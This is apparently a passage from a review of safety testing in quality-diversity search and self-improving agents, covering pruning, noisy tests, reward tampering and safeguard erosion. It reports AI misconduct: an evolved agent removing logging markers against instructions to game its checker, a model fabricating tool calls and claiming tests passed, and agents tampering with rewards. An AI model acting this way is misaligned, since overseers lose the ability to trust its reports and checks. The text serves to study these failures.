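Going back to the last version that passed is unreliable if it passed under the old rules. When Zhang and colleagues retested the most recent such program in each of the 72 histories, 20 were unsafe and another 15 had other faults. A fallback has to pass the current tests, and if no stored program does, the system has to pause. In 24 histories, they introduced a requirement that made every stored program fail, including the original. A correct program appeared after one generation in 23 histories and after two in the other. A QD archive can pause a single niche by leaving its cell empty while the rest of the search continues.

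### Editing from a safe original

Zhang and colleagues also compared starting the next repair from the failed program with starting it from the safe original. They again took 42 failed programs, this time with the three editors that had produced them. The editor had the same information about the failures, the same tests and the same keep rule in both conditions. After six generations, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the editor started from the failed program, compared with one when it started from the original.

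An inherited fault can be small. In one recorded case, a program checked the scope, expiry and remaining uses of a person's consent before reusing it, but not whether the consent belonged to the current state of the system. It carried out two more actions after the person withdrew consent. The repair added a single comparison. An editor that starts from the failed program has to find that missing comparison, whereas the original program may never have reused consent.

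The advantage depended on the editor. Of the three editors, Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point, and Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of the difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each edited all 42 programs, the only one left unsafe was a program Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited from the failed version. With strong editors, the starting point made almost no difference to the final result, though unsafe code could still run in the meantime.

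Going back to the original also discards useful improvements. In another study, 288 histories started from correct programs but did not use the full set of tests until the fourth generation. Editing the current program cut the resources needed to run it by 61 percent on average, but only 193 histories ended with a fully correct program. Editing the original saved 48 percent, and 269 histories ended correctly. When full testing began at the first generation, all 288 ended correctly and the saving was 43 percent, so preventing faults saved only 5 percentage points less than trying to repair them by returning to the original.

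This approach suits a language model, which can rewrite any part of a program in one edit, much better than it suits small random mutations. In the five-cell example, no child of a slow walk in cell 1 can land in cell 5, so a search that always returned to its original gait would never find a run. Returning to the nearest safe ancestor would work better, because that ancestor is the brisk walk in cell 3, which produces a run about once in 1,000 attempts.

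All these results assume that the tests are correct, that the editor does not change, and that a safe original is known. The assumption about the editor matters most for systems such as the DGM, whose main version has each parent edit its own code. If the fault lies in how the parent edits, giving it a safe original to revise may not help. The tasks were also built around permissions that can go stale, which is where old test results mislead, so 22 in 48 is not an estimate of how often ordinary archives fail. In a separate test with airline and retail customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in unauthorised actions over six generations.

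### What mass extinctions can show

Some experiments have removed far more than one branch, with good results. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, evolved controllers for a wheeled robot in a maze and a two-legged walking robot. A robot's niche was the grid square where it finished. Every 300 to 900 generations, an extinction emptied all but five randomly chosen niches.

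After 5,000 generations, the populations that had gone through extinctions were more evolvable, meaning that mutations of a typical controller reached more niches. The researchers generated 200 mutants of each controller and counted the niches they landed in. Extinctions every 600 generations also improved performance significantly in both tasks, and no extinction schedule made it significantly worse. The best two-legged walker from the runs with extinctions went almost twice as far as the best from the runs without them.

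*Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events* (2015), by the same researchers, reports that extinctions helped searches that aim for diversity but did not similarly help searches that aim for a single objective. *Supplemental Figures for "Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events"* (2015) includes a maze task in which extinctions made an objective-based search less evolvable. QD search aims for diversity as well as quality, so it may well share some of the benefit.

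These experiments do not show that pruning unsafe branches is harmless, because the extinctions were random. A lineage that has spread through many niches is likely to have a member in one of the five that survive, so repeated extinctions favour lineages that spread quickly. Deleting a whole branch works against these lineages, because a widespread lineage loses more solutions and has no surviving members to refill the empty niches. If the original solution was unsafe but most of its descendants are safe, the search may lose one of its most productive lineages.

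Random extinction would be a poor way to remove unsafe ancestry. Suppose an unsafe elite's branch fills 10 of 1,000 niches and an extinction spares five niches chosen at random. The branch disappears about 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent, it usually holds one of the five surviving niches and grows to about a fifth of the archive as the niches refill, so its average share across all outcomes is still 1 percent.

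Restarting an archive can also improve coverage. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) describes a search for varied decks in a card game. MAP-Elites first built an inner archive using a neural network's predictions of game results, and the program then tested the best decks in the real game engine. Restarting the inner archive each time gave better coverage and a higher QD-score than keeping it, probably because each restart missed different niches, which left fewer gaps in the combined results. A second archive kept the decks that had done well in the real engine, so restarts did not discard them.

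Pruning an unsafe branch has no such backup unless the designer provides one. In the five-cell example, suppose the designer blocks cell 4 and deletes the run in cell 5 because its parent fell. Only the walks in cells 1 to 3 remain, and the search needs another 3,000 evaluations on average to find a run, whereas retesting the deleted run would have taken one evaluation.

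## What if the safety test is wrong?

Penalties, filters, separate archives and pruning all depend on a safety test, which can err in two ways. It can pass an unsafe solution (a missed alarm), which may then breed or reach users. It can also fail a safe solution (a false alarm), so the search loses that solution and anything it might have led to. Either error can come from stale scores, a badly trained dynamics model or even a fresh trial on the real robot.

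QD search is especially likely to find unsafe behaviours that a safety test passes, because it looks for new kinds of behaviour, while whoever wrote the test had particular failures in mind. Suppose a program records a fall whenever the robot's body drops below 10 cm. This catches walks that collapse, but it misses a gait that flips the robot onto its back, with folded legs propping the body up at 12 cm. An ordinary optimiser might never try such a gait, but a QD search may store it just for its unusual descriptor.

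The archive adds a second problem because it keeps the solution with the best recorded score in each niche, and a measurement error in a solution's favour makes that solution more likely to be kept.

### Chance errors and blind spots

Suppose a search produces 5,000 unsafe candidates and the test misses 2 percent of them, so 100 pass. If every candidate has to pass three tests whose errors are independent, the expected number that get through is

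5,000 · 0.02³ = 0.04

and about 24 out of 25 such searches admit none. The extra tests cost little for unsafe candidates, since only about 100 need a second test and two a third. Safe candidates usually need all three, and they face more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe candidates, three tests together fail 14 percent.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 passed by chance, and the other 50 passed because they flip onto their backs, which a height measurement doesn't detect. Two more height measurements will catch almost all of the first 50 and none of the others. A different kind of test, such as a sensor for which way up the robot is, would catch far more than measuring height a tenth time.

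Breeding widens the difference between chance errors and blind spots. If a gait that falls passes by luck, a child that also falls still has a 98 percent chance of failing its own test. But the child of a gait that flips probably flips too, and passes for the same reason its parent did. Unsafe gaits that the test can't detect can therefore fill a whole branch of the archive, and retesting them with the same test would clear them all.

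Even chance errors can let an unsafe solution past a hard filter if the search lasts long enough. In the five-cell example, about 3.4 percent of children fall into cell 4 before the search finds its first running gait. If the test misses 2 percent of falls, a falling gait enters the archive about once in 1,500 evaluations and a running gait appears about once in 3,000, so the falling gait enters first in about two searches out of three. With three independent tests, a falling gait enters first in fewer than one search in 1,000.

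### Lucky measurements

MAP-Elites is vulnerable to luck when it tests each solution only once. *Extract-QD Framework* gives the example of a slow robot controller that appears to be the fastest because of a sensor glitch. It replaces a better controller in its cell, and then only an even luckier one can replace it. Errors in the descriptor cause similar trouble. If a sensor reports that a four-legged walk uses only three legs, that walk will outscore the real three-legged gaits and replace them. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) points out that such an archive also covers less of the behaviour space than it appears to.

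Recorded scores can overstate performance enough to mislead comparisons between algorithms. In one simulated hopping task in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than another method, but its solutions scored lower than recorded when the researchers ran them again.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the bias on four simulated robot tasks by re-evaluating stored solutions 512 times. MAP-Elites overstated the quality of its archive more than the methods designed for noise. On a two-legged walking task, its corrected archive was worse than one filled with random solutions. Their explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of the same solution until one scores well by chance.

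A safety test can let an unsafe solution into the archive if the search tries enough near-copies of it. If 100 near-copies of an unsafe gait each have an independent 2 percent chance of passing, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one passes and becomes eligible for the archive.

Testing every candidate several times before admitting it, the obvious remedy, did surprisingly badly in Flageat and Cully's experiments. On two of the four tasks it found a smaller range of solutions than other methods, and with the smallest budget it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. This is partly because a budget of 1,024 trials covers only 128 candidates if each needs eight. Flageat and Cully also suspect that strict testing removes stepping stones, since early gaits are often unreliable and reliable ones may descend from them.

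Admitting solutions first and retesting them later looked more promising. Two methods that re-evaluate the whole archive in every generation did best on the hardest task, provided the budget was large enough. *Extract-QD Framework* proposes an algorithm called Extract-ME, which reduces the retesting by reserving only a quarter of its trials for stored solutions. With 128 trials per generation, it tests 96 new candidates and retests 32 old ones. Each cell also holds up to eight solutions, so if a retest shows that the best one belongs elsewhere, another can take its place.

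If retesting is delayed, an unsafe gait can breed until it is retested. Repeated tests before release would still protect users, but to keep unsafe gaits out of the ancestry, the search must test gaits repeatedly before they breed, which risks losing stepping stones.

These methods also estimate a solution's average performance, while a safety constraint may concern its worst. A gait that falls in 10 percent of trials has a 73 percent chance of completing three in a row without a fall. To be 95 percent confident that a gait falls in fewer than 1 percent of trials, a designer needs about 300 trials without a fall. *Extract-QD Framework* notes that a very fast controller may also be more likely to fall, so the fastest gaits may need this testing most.

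### Reusing the same test

A test can also become less reliable because the search keeps using it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

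With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In the runs where Hu and Tang could check every proposal, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first generation were real improvements, so a rewrite that looked better often just suited the questions in the selection set.

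These loops measured accuracy, not safety, and they keep only one instruction at a time. A QD archive may fare worse because it picks a separate winner for each niche, so an archive with a thousand cells has a thousand chances to keep a solution that happens to suit the test.

The remedy is to reserve some safety scenarios solely for judging the finished archive. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. If the designer uses the reserved scenarios to decide what to keep, their results become biased in the same way as those of the original test.

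### When the highest score comes from cheating

The errors so far have been accidents of measurement, but a search can also find solutions that score well because they exploit the measure. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that researchers in evolutionary computation know this problem well. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans may make new messes to clean up. Lehman also mentions an experiment in which evolution produced a wide variety of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. If a QD search uses a neural network as its safety test, it could find a similar variety of unsafe solutions that the network labels safe.

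Diversity can also help, because an honest solution may survive in a niche where it doesn't have to compete with cheating ones. Nilsen (2021) tested this in two small grid worlds in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, a master's thesis from the University of Oslo. In the first, an agent is meant to push a diamond into a goal area and leave the rocks outside. It can also step on squares that change the reward so that pushing rocks into the goal scores points. The honest solution scores 93 points and the best tampering one scores 300. In the second, the agent is meant to water tomato plants, but on one square every plant appears watered. Standing there scores about 54 points, while agents trained to water the plants properly score about 15.

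Nilsen compared NEAT, which selects for fitness, with novelty search and two QD algorithms, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition. In the last of these, each solution competes on fitness with its nearest neighbours. Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times, with a million evaluations per run. The algorithms were given only the reward, but Nilsen also recorded a safety score for how well the agent did the intended task.

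In the diamond task, with a descriptor based on where the diamond and rocks ended up, both QD algorithms found the ideal honest solution and kept it in all ten runs. Novelty search also found it but lost it in some runs. NEAT replaced its honest solutions with tampering ones, and its best safety score fell to zero. The descriptor probably explains much of this, because an agent that leaves the rocks outside the goal usually lands in a different cell from one that pushes them in, so the tampering agent doesn't replace it despite scoring higher.

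The tomato task shows why that separation matters. When the descriptor counted the plants watered and the squares visited, the diversity-seeking algorithms kept some agents that did the job, though seldom very well. Nilsen also tried generic descriptors that recorded only the agent's moves. With these, none of the algorithms found good solutions that avoided tampering, and with local competition every agent in all ten final populations tampered. Different sequences of moves counted as different behaviour even when they all led to the tampering square.

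An archive can also preserve an honest solution without the designer being able to identify it. Average safety in the QD populations fell during the diamond runs as more agents tampered, and MAP-Elites could store up to 10,000 agents. Nilsen could pick out the honest ones using the hidden safety score. A designer without such a score would see an archive in which the cheating agents have the highest rewards, and the search would keep breeding from them.

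Agents that can edit their own code can also interfere with the test. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the language model behind its coding agents sometimes made up a tool call and its result, for example claiming that software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers ran 150 rounds of self-modification to evolve agents that didn't do this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, the system added special markers to the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker treated the call as made up.

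Agent 96 reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 by removing, against its instructions, the logging markers that the checker looked for. Repeating the check would have produced another perfect score, and a search that favours high scores would be more likely to choose agent 114 as a parent.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, having found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. This was not enough because the agent could still alter what the checker read, so the test's inputs need protection as well as its code. *Darwin Godel Machine* suggests exploring the use of a component that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The incident is a single case and did no harm, since the agents ran in an isolated environment, but it shows that a perfect score can be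 a reason to look more closely.

### Faults that a passing child can carry

A descendant can also pass an accurate test and still be less safe than its ancestors, most simply by losing a property that nobody is testing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built up a memory of useful strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent. Strategies were selected for programming success, so the change would not have appeared in the agent's scores.

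A harder case is when the test covers the harm but several safeguards prevent it. Suppose a gait keeps a robot upright on a smooth floor with a wide stance and a quick corrective step, either of which would be enough. A child that loses the corrective step still passes every trial on that floor. The robot may then fall if the next child also loses some of the stance width, or if it moves to gravel, where it needs both safeguards.

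Liu and Long (2026) studied this kind of loss in language-model agents in *Masked Erosion*. Each agent was a fixed model with written instructions that included four safeguards against one kind of harm. They measured how often harm occurred with each combination of safeguards, then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In most loops, each generation proposed a child with one fewer safeguard, and the acceptance rule determined whether the child replaced its parent.

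The table covers one of the two test environments, with six loops per rule. A loop ended unprotected if the final agent caused harm in more than 5 percent of risky tasks. Spare protection, which started at 2, is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would leave the agent unprotected.

| A child replaces its parent if it | Loops that ended unprotected | Spare protection at the end, on average | Harm under a weaker model |
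|---|---|---|---|
| solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| solves more tasks and does no new harm in the same batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| solves more tasks and passes a 120-run safety audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| is better by a statistical test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large safety audit worked as intended, since no loop that used it ended with an unprotected agent. But losing one more safeguard would have left five of the six final agents from those loops unprotected. When So and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a weaker one, which relied on different safeguards, those agents caused harm in 21 percent of risky tasks.

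A bigger audit would be an inefficient way to find the problem. A child that has lost one safeguard does almost no extra harm while another still works, so the test has very little to detect. According to So and colleagues, catching an increase of 0.8 percentage points four times in five takes about 200 paired trials. The fourth rule works better because it tests what would happen if another safeguard failed. For a robot, the equivalent would be pushing it or locking a joint during the trial.

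The statistical test preserved the most protection in this environment, where removing a safeguard hardly affected task success. It did much worse when a safeguard made the tasks harder. In the second environment, at one level of added difficulty, all six loops stayed protected when the rule compared parent and child on 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when it compared them on 40. The larger sample made it easier to detect that the less protected child solved more tasks. A more accurate measure of performance can therefore make safety worse if the rule measures only performance.

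The researchers planted most of these losses deliberately, so the counts don't measure how often they happen in practice. The harm was also much smaller under two stronger models. Among final agents that were still safe under the original model, the statistical test's advantage over the other rules was about 30 percentage points under the weaker model and 2.5 points under the stronger ones.

### The cost of a stricter test

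A designer who distrusts a test can require stronger evidence that a candidate has passed. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects agents that revise their own written skills while learning to trade in a simulated market. They compared an open rule for accepting revisions with one that required evidence of improvement and checked for regressions, then tested every candidate on episodes that neither rule had used.

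| | Open rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revisions accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better revisions missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Agreement between the rule's check and the later test | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |

"Harmful" here means that a revision reduced later performance, not that it broke a safety constraint. The stricter rule accepted half as many harmful revisions, mainly because it accepted far fewer revisions overall. Its check was no better at predicting which revisions would help.

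So and colleagues found a larger drawback. Their statistical test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8 percent of decisions, compared with 96 percent for the rule that accepted any higher score. When they relaxed the test enough to accept 54 percent of such improvements, it also accepted 17 percent of the children that had lost a redundant safeguard. Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules, and none beat the simple one over whole runs.

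Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better measurement can reduce both. Suppose the tilt limit is 30 degrees and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. One gait has a true tilt of 29 degrees and another has a true tilt of 32.

| Rule | Unsafe gait passes | Safe gait fails |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, pass mark 30 | 2.3% | 16% |
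| One reading, pass mark 29 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average of four readings, pass mark 30 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The stricter pass mark removes most of the missed alarms but rejects half of the trials of a safe gait. In a QD search, these rejections most affect niches where every safe gait is close to the limit, and those niches may end up empty. Averaging four readings reduces both kinds of error but requires four times as many readings.

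Averaging helps only if the errors are random. Suppose the sensor reads 3 degrees too low whenever the robot runs. An unsafe run at 32 degrees then gives readings around 29 and passes 84 percent of the time on one reading and 98 percent of the time on the average of four. The extra readings make the designer more confident in the wrong answer. Only a different instrument, or a person watching the robot, would reveal the mistake.
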